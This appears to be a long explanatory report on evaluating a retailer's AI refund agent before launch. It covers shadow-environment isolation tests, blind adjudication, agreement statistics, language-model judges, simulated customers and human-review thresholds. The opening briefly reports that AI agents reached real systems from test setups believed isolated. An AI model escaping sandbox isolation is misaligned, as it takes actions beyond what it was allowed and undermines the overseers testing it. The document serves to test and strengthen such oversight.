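In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had reached real systems from test setups the developers believed were isolated. The retailer should therefore test whether its shadow environment is isolated before giving the agent any customers' requests.

To check that the shadow environment has no side effects, the company can create a test customer with a real email address, a store account and a company payment card. An engineer then sends every write command through the agent's account and checks whether an email arrives, the balance changes or money reaches the card. The engineer should send the commands directly, because if the agent happens not to attempt a forbidden action, the test doesn't show what would have stopped it.

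Each safeguard needs its own test. The agent's credentials should not allow changes to the order database even when interception is switched off. Interception should refuse and log any call to an unfamiliar tool. The engineer also has to check the systems themselves, because the log may list an email as blocked when the mail server sent it anyway.

Once the trial starts, the retailer can search its live systems every day for changes made under the agent's account. There should be none, and even one is a reason to stop the trial until someone explains it. The engineers should repeat the full test whenever they add a tool or change a permission.

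## Settling disagreements between agent and worker

After a shadow month without side effects, the retailer has two decisions on each of its 10,000 refund requests but doesn't know which were right. To find out, it needs *adjudication*, a later judgement by someone who made neither decision.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

When the agent and the worker disagree, either may be wrong, or both choices may be acceptable, as with some goodwill payments. They can also both be wrong when they agree. For example, if neither notices that a customer has already had a refund, both will decide to refund her again and the log will show a match.

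Medical laboratories have the same problem when they compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the disease. The two tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%, but a more reliable method shows that both are wrong about seven of them, missing the disease in six and wrongly finding it in one.

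A better agent can have a lower agreement rate. If workers are right 92% of the time and each request has only one right answer, a perfect agent will agree with them on only 92% of requests. An agent that copied the workers' mistakes would agree with them more often.

The agreement rate also depends on the mix of cases. In the FDA example, the tests agree on 88.2% of patients with the disease and 98.2% of those without it. With four times as many healthy patients, overall agreement would rise from 95.9% to 97.5%, even though neither test had changed. On the refund desk, a January full of simple gift returns could also raise the rate.

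### What counts as a match

For structured decisions, a program can compare the action, the amount, the payment method and the recipient. The retailer might let amounts differ by a cent because of rounding, but the recipient has to be identical. The steps before the decision don't have to match, since it doesn't matter whether someone reads the policy before or after looking up the order.

The rule for customer replies has to compare what the replies commit the retailer to, not their wording. A reviewer can list each reply's promises, the reasons it gives and anything it asks the customer to do. A reply that refunds the $80 and lets the customer keep the jacket doesn't match one that only refunds the $80.

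The agent and the workers made the same choice on 9,200 requests, and on 8,900 of those they also chose the same amount. Suppose their replies conflict on 100 of those 8,900. The strictest rule counts a request as an agreement only if the choice and amount match and the replies don't conflict. Under that rule, they agree on 8,800 requests and disagree on 1,200, so the agreement rate is 88%.

The matching rule also has to cover requests that the agent didn't finish. Leaving them out would make the agent look better than it is, because they are probably the hard ones. For medical tests with unclear results, the FDA suggests reporting performance twice, once with them counted as positive and once as negative. The retailer could similarly report one figure that counts unfinished requests as disagreements and another that counts them as escalations. It should choose the matching rule before anyone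 sees the results, or a manager who wants to launch may pick the one that gives the highest agreement rate.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people who both approve most requests will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

κ = (p − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here p is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept approving at their usual rate but ignored the details of the case. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

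To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the retailer looks only at whether each of them pays.

| | Worker pays | Worker doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | 8,750 | 250 |
| Agent wouldn't pay | 250 | 750 |

The agent and the worker agree on 95% of requests. Each pays 90% of the time, so by chance both would pay on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of requests and neither would pay on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.72.

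Kappa is good at exposing an agent that ignores the details of a case. An agent that paid every request would agree with the workers 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, an extract from a statistics textbook, describes an observer who always answers "no" and agrees with a colleague on 80% of cases, but also has a kappa of 0.

But kappa is hard to interpret when one answer dominates. If the agent and the workers each paid half of all requests and still agreed on 95%, kappa would be 0.90 instead of 0.72. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) shows this with two tables that mimic a study of joint X-rays. In both tables, two doctors agree on 38 of 46 patients. Kappa is 0.45 when the doctors see the disease getting worse in 80% of patients, and 0.63 when they see it in 37%.

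They recommend calculating agreement separately for each answer. For non-payment, this means doubling the 750 requests that neither would pay and dividing by that 1,500 plus the 500 disagreements, which gives 75%. For payment, it gives 97%. So of all the refusals by the agent and the worker, one in four was for a request the other would have paid. The retailer couldn't have learned this from the 95% or from kappa, and it can't tell from any of these figures who was right.

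### Judging the cases blind

A judge who knows which decision came from the agent may favour it or hold it to a higher standard. The retailer can prevent this with a procedure like the following:

1. Someone draws a random sample of the requests on which the agent and the worker agreed, and another of those on which they disagreed.
2. Software puts both decisions in the same format and removes names, times and other clues to their source. A decision that took two minutes would give the agent away.
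3. A judge reads the evidence available at the time and writes down the right decision. This is the *reference answer*, the one the retailer treats as correct when it scores the others.
4. The judge then sees the two decisions, labelled A and B in random order, and chooses one of four verdicts: A is right, B is right, both are acceptable or both are wrong.
5. Another judge does the same without seeing the first one's verdict. If they differ, a third judge decides.

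Afterwards the software matches A and B to the agent and the worker.

Judges should see everything that either the agent or the worker could have used before the cutoff. If the worker refused a refund because of something the customer admitted on a phone call that the agent couldn't access, the agent's decision to pay is still wrong. The judge should record the missing call as the cause, because the remedy is to improve the agent's data rather than the agent itself. Judges shouldn't see what happened later, because a complaint doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, and the log can't show how the customer would have responded to the agent's decision, which never took effect.

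Judges who write their own answer before seeing the two decisions are less swayed by them, and may be more likely to notice when both are wrong. They also don't know at that point whether the agent and the worker agreed. The FDA similarly advises that when experts have to construct a standard for a medical test, they should do so independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

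The retailer can check whether the blinding works by asking the refund judges to guess which decision was the agent's. If they are right much more than half the time, the software needs to remove more clues. Alcobaça and colleagues ran a similar test, putting 50 real customer conversations and 50 simulated ones in the same format and having bank experts guess which were real.

With four possible verdicts, the third judge may choose one that neither of the others chose. The retailer should decide in advance how to handle this, perhaps by having the three discuss the case and counting it separately if they still can't agree.

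### From 800 verdicts to 10,000 requests

Judging all 10,000 requests would take too much staff time, so the retailer's judges decide 400 requests on which the agent and worker agreed and 400 on which they disagreed. To scale the results up to all 10,000, the retailer counts each sampled agreement as 22 requests and each sampled disagreement as three.

| Verdict | In the sample | Scaled up | Is the agent right? | Is the worker right? |
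|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed and right | 388 (97%) | 8,536 | Yes | Yes |
| Agreed and wrong | 12 (3%) | 264 | No | No |
| Disagreed, agent right | 160 (40%) | 480 | Yes | No |
| Disagreed, worker right | 180 (45%) | 540 | No | Yes |
| Disagreed, both acceptable | 40 (10%) | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| Disagreed, both wrong | 20 (5%) | 60 | No | No |

The agent is right on 8,536 + 480 + 120 = 9,136 requests, or 91.4%. The workers are right on 8,536 + 540 + 120 = 9,196, or 92.0%. The agreement rate of 88% is lower than both, so a manager who used it as the agent's accuracy would underestimate the agent.

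The scaling matters because disagreements make up half of the 800 judged requests but only 12% of the desk's work. Without it, the agent's measured accuracy would be 73.5% (588 of 800).

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, showed how to make such estimates for medical tests and calculate their uncertainty. In their invented example, they divide 3,000 specimens into four groups, one for each combination of results from two cheaper tests, then apply an accurate but expensive test to 200 specimens from each group. Testing these 800 specimens gives an estimate as precise as testing 1,450 chosen without regard to group.

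The refund desk benefits even more when it compares the agent with the workers. A simple random sample of 800 requests would include only about 96 disagreements, and the gap between the agent's accuracy and the workers' would be uncertain by about 2.1 points either way. With 400 disagreements, the uncertainty is about 0.9 points. That is still larger than the workers' measured lead of 0.6 points, so they could have been as much as 1.5 points better that month, or the agent 0.3 points better. Judging the other 800 disagreements would remove this sampling error. The agent's and workers' accuracy figures are each uncertain by about 1.5 points, mainly because the estimate of shared errors is based on 12 requests.

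### If judges see only the disagreements

Judging only the disagreements would save money but overstate the accuracy of both the agent and the workers. If the retailer assumed that all 8,800 agreed requests were right, when only 97% were, the agent's accuracy would appear to be 94.0% and the workers' 94.6%, both 2.6 points too high. The gap of 0.6 points would stay the same because a shared error counts equally against both.

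The retailer can therefore estimate whether the agent or the worker is right more often by judging only their disagreements, but it can't estimate how often either is wrong. It would also miss the 264 errors they share. Some of these may come from a mistake in its written policy, which would mislead both the agent and a new worker.

Medical researchers call this shortcut *discrepant analysis*. They run a new test and an older one on every specimen, then use a third test only where the first two disagree. Some then replace the older test's result with the third test's wherever those two differ, and recalculate the new test's performance. In the FDA example, the third test agrees with the new one on eight of nine disagreements. After the replacements, the new test appears to miss one of 46 patients with the disease, when it actually misses seven of 51.

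Replacing results this way can raise agreement but never lower it, because nobody checks the cases where the tests already agree. The FDA notes that agreement would rise even if a coin toss replaced the third test. On the refund desk, the judges found the agent's decision right or acceptable in half of the 1,200 disagreements. Counting those 600 as agreements would raise the agreement rate from 88% to 94%, about the same increase as settling the disagreements by coin toss.

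Published evaluations have retested only the conflicting results. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* describes a test for two bacteria that cause pneumonia. For one of them, the paper first reports that the test detected 91% of the infected specimens and was negative for 96% of the others. After the conflicting results were retested, it reports 100% for both. The test may have been that accurate, but this kind of retesting couldn't show whether it was.

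Statisticians have criticised the practice for decades. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, rejected it outright, and *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that it usually makes a test look better than it is. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says researchers typically advise against it. Hawkins and colleagues are less severe. They point out that comparing a new test directly with an imperfect one is also biased, usually against the new test, and that either method may give the result closer to the truth. But they and the FDA conclude that researchers have to check at least some of the cases where the tests agree.

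Investigating disagreements is worthwhile even if the results don't change the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports further tests on specimens with conflicting results but leaves the original performance figures unchanged. A retailer that can't also judge the requests where agent and worker agreed could likewise report the agreement rate separately from the verdicts on disagreements.

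### How often experts disagree

Adjudication works only if the judges can recognise the right answer, and experts often disagree about what it is. Bland describes ten analysts who watched recordings of families talking and classified 40 statements by whether the speaker was acting as an adult, a parent or a child. All ten agreed on only eight statements, and their kappa was 0.43. Even factual questions can get inconsistent answers. Eight of 94 schoolchildren gave one answer on a questionnaire and another to an interviewer when asked whether they had ever smoked.

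Breast screening is a useful comparison for the refund desk because many programmes have two people read each mammogram. In *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013), the two readers had disagreed on 57 of 670 confirmed cancers, or 8.5%. In each of those 57 cases, one reader had missed a cancer.

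When two readers disagree about a screening result, some hospitals have a third reader decide, and others discuss the case at a meeting. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports 5,635 disagreements over two rounds of screening at one English service. Arbitration sent 1,519 of the women (27%) for further tests, and 128 of them had cancer. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports that meetings about 815 women at a unit in Northern Ireland led to 312 recalls, which found 40 cancers.

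Arbitration therefore spared most of these women further tests and still found cancers that one reader would have missed. The counts don't show how many cancers the arbitrators missed, because women they sent back to routine screening had no further tests at the time. Robinson and Johnston's unit also monitored cancers that appeared between screenings, which can reveal some of those mistakes.

A hospital in Bath also reviews agreements, but only those where both readers wanted to recall the woman. According to Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues in *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?*, its weekly meeting discussed 395 patients over 18 months and decided that 183 didn't need recalling. The meeting didn't cover mammograms that both readers had passed as normal, so it couldn't catch cancers they had both missed.

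The retailer has to rely on its judges because no independent test, like a biopsy in medicine, can settle a disputed refund. Of the 400 disagreements, the judges sided with the workers in 180 and the agent in 160. If the two judges differed on 80 of the 400, a different third judge could easily have moved ten verdicts from the workers to the agent and erased the workers' lead. The retailer should publish how often its judges differed alongside the accuracy figures, and have new people judge a few of the cases again.

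### Language models as judges

A language model could judge all 10,000 requests in a few hours. So far, organisations mostly use such models to supplement human judges. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who run agents in live or pilot use and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the answers date from 2025.

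Agreement between a model and people depends heavily on the task. Independent human labels matched the model's 79% of the time in the 2026 DyMT-ESB study, but supported only 40% of GPT-4's suggestions in the 2025 experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara. Neither figure measures agreement with experts, so the retailer can't assume either applies to refunds.

Language-model judges are also known to sometimes favour an answer because of its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing. The retailer can test for position bias by swapping A and B and counting how many verdicts change. Putting both decisions in the same short format reduces the effect of length. The retailer should also choose a judge from a different developer than the agent's. A second copy of the agent's model may misread the same clause and approve the agent's mistake, though models from different developers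 can also share errors.

Narrow questions are easier to check than a general verdict. Alcobaça and colleagues had a small model act as a judge, answering pass-or-fail questions such as whether the bank's agent had verified what the customer entered. The bank had compared its standard set of these judges with human annotations, and the researchers say every new judge needs its own check.

The refund desk can use its 800 human verdicts for that check, but the agreement rate alone would mislead it again. Suppose the model reviews the 400 agreed requests, of which 12 are wrong. It catches four of the 12 and wrongly rejects 20 of the other 388, so it matches the human judges on 372 requests, or 93%. A model that approved everything would match them on 388, or 97%, and catch no errors. It is more useful to know that this model misses two-thirds of the shared errors and that only one in six of its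 rejections is right.

Such a model could still help find more cases for people to read. It could also compare the wording of replies, where its mistakes matter less and are easier to spot. But the accuracy figures should come from the human verdicts.

### Weighing errors by harm

An accuracy of 91.4% counts every error equally. But needlessly escalating a request wastes ten minutes of a supervisor's time, while wrongly refusing a refund denies a customer money she is owed. The retailer can weight each type of error by its harm, then compare the totals. Suppose the retailer sorts the 1,020 requests on which only the agent or only the worker was wrong.

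| Type of error | Weight | Only the agent wrong | Only the worker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied a refund that was due | 10 | 60 | 120 |
| Paid a refund that wasn't due | 4 | 90 | 90 |
| Minor error, such as a needless escalation | 1 | 390 | 270 |
| Total errors | | 540 | 480 |
| Total harm | | 1,350 | 1,830 |

The agent makes more errors, but the workers' errors do more harm. With these numbers, that is true only if the weights count a wrongly denied refund as worse than two minor errors. A retailer that considers only its own costs might count a wrongly denied refund as a saving. It should therefore include the customer's loss in the weights, and set them before anyone knows which errors are the agent's.

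Rare, serious errors need separate treatment because a sample can miss them. If the judges find no disastrous decision among 400 agreed requests, there could still be about 65 among the 8,800. The retailer could have people judge every request above $500 and sample only the rest, as long as it keeps the two groups separate when it scales up the results.

### What the rulings reveal about policy

Judges sometimes disagree because the policy doesn't settle the case. If nobody has defined a fault, one judge may apply the faulty-goods clause to a jacket's broken zip while another calls it wear. The policy can also contradict itself, for example if the website promises free returns on everything but the staff manual excludes sale items.

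To find these problems, the retailer should have judges name the rule behind each verdict. If judges apply different rules to the same request, or can't find a rule, someone with authority over the policy has to decide what the policy should be. When judges find both decisions acceptable, they should name the rule, or the gap in the rules, that allows both. Otherwise they may use that verdict to avoid hard cases.

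Some rulings reveal rules that staff follow but haven't written down. *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* compared software with laboratory staff who look for a drug-resistant bacterium by the colour of its colonies. When supervisors reviewed the disagreements, they found that staff had missed some colonies. In other cases, the software had flagged colonies of a borderline colour that staff knew the laboratory wouldn't normally investigate.

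The retailer may find that experienced workers on its refund desk pay late claims from loyal customers and refuse the same claims from new ones. It then has to decide whether to make this its policy. A worker can make an occasional exception, but an agent with a written rule will apply it to every customer who qualifies, and the retailer may have to defend the rule in public.

A new rule should apply only to requests that arrive after the retailer adopts it. Judging earlier requests by it would penalise the agent or the worker for not following a rule that didn't exist. If the retailer adds the rule to the agent's instructions, it needs new requests to test the change, because the ones already judged led to the rule.

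## What shadow results cannot show about multi-step agents

Judges can compare the agent's decision on a refund with the worker's because both answered the same request. In a longer conversation, they can no longer make this comparison once the agent and the worker act differently, because the customer is replying to the worker from then on.

### The divergence point

Suppose a customer writes that a $60 lamp arrived with a cracked base. The agent and the worker both search for her order, find nothing under her email address and read the policy on damaged goods. The agent would then ask for a receipt. The worker, who has seen several cracked lamps that week, offers her a $60 voucher, and she replies that she would rather have the money.

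The third step is the *divergence point*, the first step at which the agent's proposed action differs from what the human did. The customer was answering the human, so her reply makes no sense as an answer to the agent. A judge can still say whether asking for a receipt was reasonable but, as with the photograph of the jacket's zip, can't say what would have happened next.

A shadow trial can leave much of a long case untested even when the agent and the worker agree on nearly every step. If the agent's action matches the worker's with probability 0.95 at each step, independently of the other steps, then all the steps in a ten-step case match with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

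The trial tests a step fairly only if the agent would have reached that situation by itself. The first step always counts, the second counts if the first matched, the third if the first two matched, and so on. For a case of n steps, the expected number is:

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.95ⁿ) ÷ 0.05

| Steps in the case | Agreement per step | Cases that match throughout | Steps tested in situations the agent would have reached |
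|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 8.0 |
| 30 | 95% | 21% | 15.7 |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 9.6 |
| 30 | 99% | 74% | 26.0 |

With 95% agreement, nearly half the steps of a thirty-step case test the agent in situations that only the worker would have got into.

Real mismatches are unlikely to be independent, because some cases are harder than others. If the agent matched every step in half the cases and 90% of steps in the other half, agreement per step would still be 95%. About 52% of thirty-step cases would match throughout, which looks much better than the 21% expected if mismatches were independent. But in the harder half, the trial would fairly test an average of only 9.6 of the 30 steps.

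When the agent's choices match the worker's throughout a case, the customer's real reaction is evidence about how the agent would have done. These cases are probably easier than the rest, so their results overstate the agent's performance, much as selective labels overstated that of the bank's challenger. The evidence is also inexact because matching actions can be worded differently. The agent and the worker may both ask for a receipt, but a customer may answer a friendly request and ignore a curt one.

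### Resetting the agent or letting it run on

The retailer can continue past a divergence point in two ways. With a *stepwise reset*, the software gives the agent the worker's real record before each step, regardless of what the agent proposed earlier. With *free running*, the agent continues from its own action, and software simulates the customer's and tools' replies.

In the lamp case, a stepwise reset would show the agent the voucher offer and the customer's answer as if the agent had made the offer itself. It might then propose refunding her card, as the worker did, and the log would record a match. Every message is real, but each reset undoes the agent's mistakes before they can have consequences. The driving experiments showed how much that can hide. Resets can also count one disagreement several times, if the agent still proposes asking for a receipt at the fourth and fifth steps.

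Resets also give the agent information it might never have asked for. If a worker finds out that the lamp was a gift, the agent has that fact from the next step on. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling rides, with some facts missing from the records. When the models had to get those facts by asking a simulated operator, their first plan was unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks, depending on the model. When they had every fact from the start, the range was 5% to 28%. An agent could therefore do well under stepwise reset mainly because the workers asked good questions.

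Developers sometimes use stepwise scoring because they have no better option. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a language model trained to ask patients useful questions. Its developers tested it on 400 recorded conversations between pharmacists and patients. They had no faithful simulation of a patient, so they scored each turn against what the rest of the real conversation revealed.

Free running tests whether the agent can finish what it started and recover from its own errors. But when the agent asks for the receipt, a simulated customer might answer, "Of course, here it is." The agent refunds the $60 two steps later, and the case looks like a success even though the receipt was invented.

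Building the simulator from the retailer's old conversations doesn't remove this problem, because such a simulator learns how customers usually reply to workers. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about simulators for robots, but its warning applies here too. A model can predict what usually happens next in recorded data without correctly predicting what would follow from a different action.

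Tuning the agent against the simulator makes this worse. If simulated customers always have their receipts, tuning may produce an agent that asks for one every time. Yu and colleagues describe the same effect in planning software, which steers toward situations where the simulator's predictions are too optimistic. A simulator that is accurate on average can therefore still give misleading results.

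### Reweighting recorded cases

*Off-policy evaluation* avoids invented replies. It estimates how a new system would perform from cases that someone else handled, by giving more weight to those in which that person acted as the new system would have. Each recorded case gets this weight:

the product, over all steps, of (probability that the agent would take the recorded action) ÷ (probability that the workers would take it)

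Suppose that in 100 cases like the lamp, workers offered a voucher in 80 and asked for a receipt in 20. The customer was satisfied in 40 of the 80 voucher cases and 16 of the 20 receipt cases, or 56% overall. The agent would choose each action half the time. A voucher case therefore gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, and a receipt case 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5. The agent's estimated satisfaction rate is (40 × 0.625 + 16 × 2.5) ÷ 100, or 65%.

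The method fails if the agent would always ask for a receipt and workers never do. Every recorded case then has a weight of zero, so the retailer has no data for estimating the agent's results. If workers had asked for a receipt once in the 100 cases, that case would have a weight of 100, and the estimate would depend entirely on how that one customer responded.

Long cases cause a similar problem even when workers take every action fairly often. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the weights grow exponentially with the number of steps, which makes the method impractical for agents that work over many turns. If the agent is twice as likely as the workers to take each recorded action in a ten-step case, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a few such cases can outweigh the rest of the month's cases.

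The retailer also has to estimate how likely workers were to take each action, since nobody records that. As with reject inference, the result will be wrong if workers acted on something that isn't in the data, such as a phone call.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies the method to logs from a pilot of 23 sessions, reweighting a health coach's choices of tool and conversational style. It caps every weight at 50, which makes the estimate steadier but less faithful to the new system. It evaluates each turn separately and doesn't claim an unbiased estimate of how a whole course of coaching would turn out.

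Liu and colleagues instead propose a learned simulator that generates each reply as a whole. Language-model simulators generate a reply one word or part of a word at a time, so an early error can distort the rest. Liu and colleagues report that their simulator ranked agents correctly on a range of benchmark tasks, but concede that errors can still spread from one step to the next. The simulator is also designed to stay close to the recorded cases, which limits what it can show about actions no worker took.

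### When saved runs are enough

The retailer can answer some questions about supervising an agent from saved runs alone. Suppose it wants a supervisor to check every finished refund decision above a certain amount before the agent pays. Changing the limit from $200 to $100 doesn't change anything the agent did before the check, so the retailer can apply both limits to the same logs and count the refunds each would send to the supervisor. If the supervisor instead interrupts the agent halfway to point out the clause on faulty goods, the agent will act differently afterwards, and the retailer can't use the old log to see what happens next.

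*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a method for approving agents around this distinction. It calls oversight trajectory-invariant if it leaves the run unchanged and trajectory-dependent if it alters the run. You can test the first kind on saved runs, but for the second you have to run the agent again under the new rule or simulate doing so.

For oversight that leaves the run unchanged, READY works as follows:

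1. The agent completes a set of representative cases and states how confident it is in each answer.
2. On half of the cases, the evaluators look for the cheapest rule that meets a reliability target with some margin. The rule might send every answer below 80% confidence to a person.
3. They freeze the rule and apply it to the other half. The agent passes only if the lower limit of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability meets the target.

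The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is:

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 agent systems and 750 audits of patient records. One type of audit asks whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The target was 76%, and they assumed reviewers get 90% of cases right.

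| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human work. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more reliably, so its reviewers spent less time on answers that were already correct.

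The comparison is sensitive to the target because a system that states only a few confidence levels has few possible cutoffs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels, and no cutoff met the target on the first half of the cases, so it passed only by sending every case to a person. GLM-5.2 needed review on 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower limit was 72.5%.

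The weakest part of the study is its untested assumption that reviewers are 90% accurate. Reviewers receive the cases the agent was least sure of, which may also be hard for people, and they may see the agent's answer before giving their own. If they got fewer than 80.5% of these cases right, GPT-5.4 would no longer pass.

The refund desk can use the method directly for only some of its work. An agent auditing records can finish by itself because it doesn't need anyone to reply. In the lamp case, the agent can't get past its request for a receipt unless someone simulates the customer. The retailer could still test review rules on that run, but the conversation would be partly invented.

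### Nubank's simulated customers

Nubank has published live results for agents that it first tested on simulated customers. Alcobaça and colleagues describe two support agents for the bank's customers in Brazil. The first, Card Delivery, helped with bank card deliveries. Its successor, Card Management, covers a wider range of card problems and is the bank's busiest chat agent.

The study's simulator, Snowglobe, plans a mix of problems and customer styles and creates a character for each conversation. The character replies to the agent's messages, and the simulator also generates made-up results for the agent's tool calls. The conversation ends when the character achieves its goal, when that becomes impossible, or when the conversation reaches a length limit. Two of the study's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

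The team tested the simulation against four versions of Card Delivery that had already served customers. They compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each version, using a language model to score both sets on the same five criteria. Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about a quarter of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

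The team also tried a simpler simulator, in which one language model played the customer and another supplied the tool results. It ranked the version that had done best with real customers as the worst, so a retailer relying on it could have withdrawn its best agent.

Snowglobe's simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. Only 22% used 50 words or fewer over the whole conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. In the blind test, bank experts correctly identified 42 of the 50 real conversations and 35 of the 50 simulated ones.

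The team then used the simulator to develop Card Management, focusing on needless transfers to human staff. The first version made this mistake in 22.4% of simulated conversations. The next three did worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%, and the fifth reduced the rate to 16.0%. If the simulated results for the three worse versions were accurate, testing in simulation kept those versions from reaching real customers.

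Later, the team simulated more than 16,000 conversations to compare 29 configurations built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They chose Qwen3.5, although it failed 35.2% of the time when checking a card's status, compared with 2.4% for the model in use. They changed Qwen3.5's instructions to reduce those failures, then tested it with real customers.

| Live A/B test | Change in self-service rate | Change in satisfaction score |
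|---|---|---|
| Card Management against Card Delivery | +4.90 percentage points | +36.69 points |
| Card Management with Qwen3.5 against the model in use | +8.82 percentage points | −1.21 points (within chance) |

The self-service rate is the share of sessions in which customers finished without asking for human support. The satisfaction score is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. With Qwen3.5, the slowest responses became 25% faster.

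These are large improvements, but the tests don't show how much of them came from simulation. The first test compared a new agent with an older, narrower one, not with a version of Card Management developed without simulated customers. The team also reports that a new version took 4.4 days on average, down from 21.2, but those figures come from two different agents.

The study most strongly supports using simulation as a filter. Alcobaça and colleagues simulate a change to decide whether to test it live, and rely on the live test for small or unclear differences. Simulated tools also can't show how long the bank's real systems take to respond or what lasting changes the agent makes in them.

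### How simulated customers differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares people with simulated customers on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer on 165 tasks with the same agent. By τ-bench's automatic check, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

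Most of the general-purpose models made the agent's job too easy. They gave names and order numbers before the agent asked, and rarely objected when something went wrong. When GPT-4o, an older model, played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and only 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating customers. When the researchers told one model how people behave, some of its habits became more realistic, but it resembled people less overall.

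The automatic check was also a problem, because the people playing the customer judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. A retailer could therefore have perfectly realistic customers and still misjudge its agent by comparing only the final records.

Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an older agent on 18 retail tasks. On tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Part of each gap may be chance, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty well, but the simulator's errors clearly didn't all favour the agent.

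The choice of simulator also mattered. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of 115 retail tasks. Simulation was less accurate for some groups, too. Averaged across difficulty levels, simulated and real success rates differed by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A retailer that relied on simulated customers could therefore fail to notice that its agent serves some customers badly.

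The people in these studies were role-playing, so they may have been more patient than someone with a broken lamp and $60 at stake. Even so, they were less helpful than a simulator. In the planning study by Tang and colleagues, 43% of people's replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. The simulator's replies became more realistic when the researchers adjusted it to match 79 recorded sessions with people.

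The retailer can use its shadow logs for a similar adjustment. Where the agent's message was equivalent to the worker's, the log contains a real customer's answer. The retailer can have the simulator answer the same messages and compare how often simulated and real customers supply a receipt, ignore a question or get angry. The simulator may still be wrong after a message that no worker sends. To check those cases, the retailer can have people repeat a small set of the simulated tasks, both easy and hard, as Zhou and colleagues advise.

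### Effects that appear only in live use

Even a perfect simulation of each conversation would treat the cases as separate, but after launch, the agent's decisions in one month can change the cases it receives the next.

Once the agent is live, customers may learn which claims it approves. If it pays any claim under $50 without a photograph, someone will eventually post that online. A fraudster can find the limit by sending claims for $40, $45 and $50, then use it until the retailer notices. Shadow results can't show this behavior, because customers receive only the workers' answers during the shadow month and can't learn anything about the agent from them.

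The workers' queue changes as well. Suppose 7,000 of the desk's 10,000 monthly requests are simple and take a worker 6 minutes each, while the other 3,000 take 20 minutes each. The average is 10.2 minutes. If the agent takes over the simple requests, a manager who uses that average will plan 510 hours for the remaining 3,000, but those requests will take 1,000 hours. Quick replies may also encourage more people to ask for refunds.

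Workers who see only difficult cases may get out of practice with ordinary ones, and new staff will have fewer easy cases to learn on. This could matter most when the agent breaks down and all 10,000 customers' requests go back to people. It could also gradually make reviewers less accurate, and any rule for sending cases to a person depends on their accuracy.

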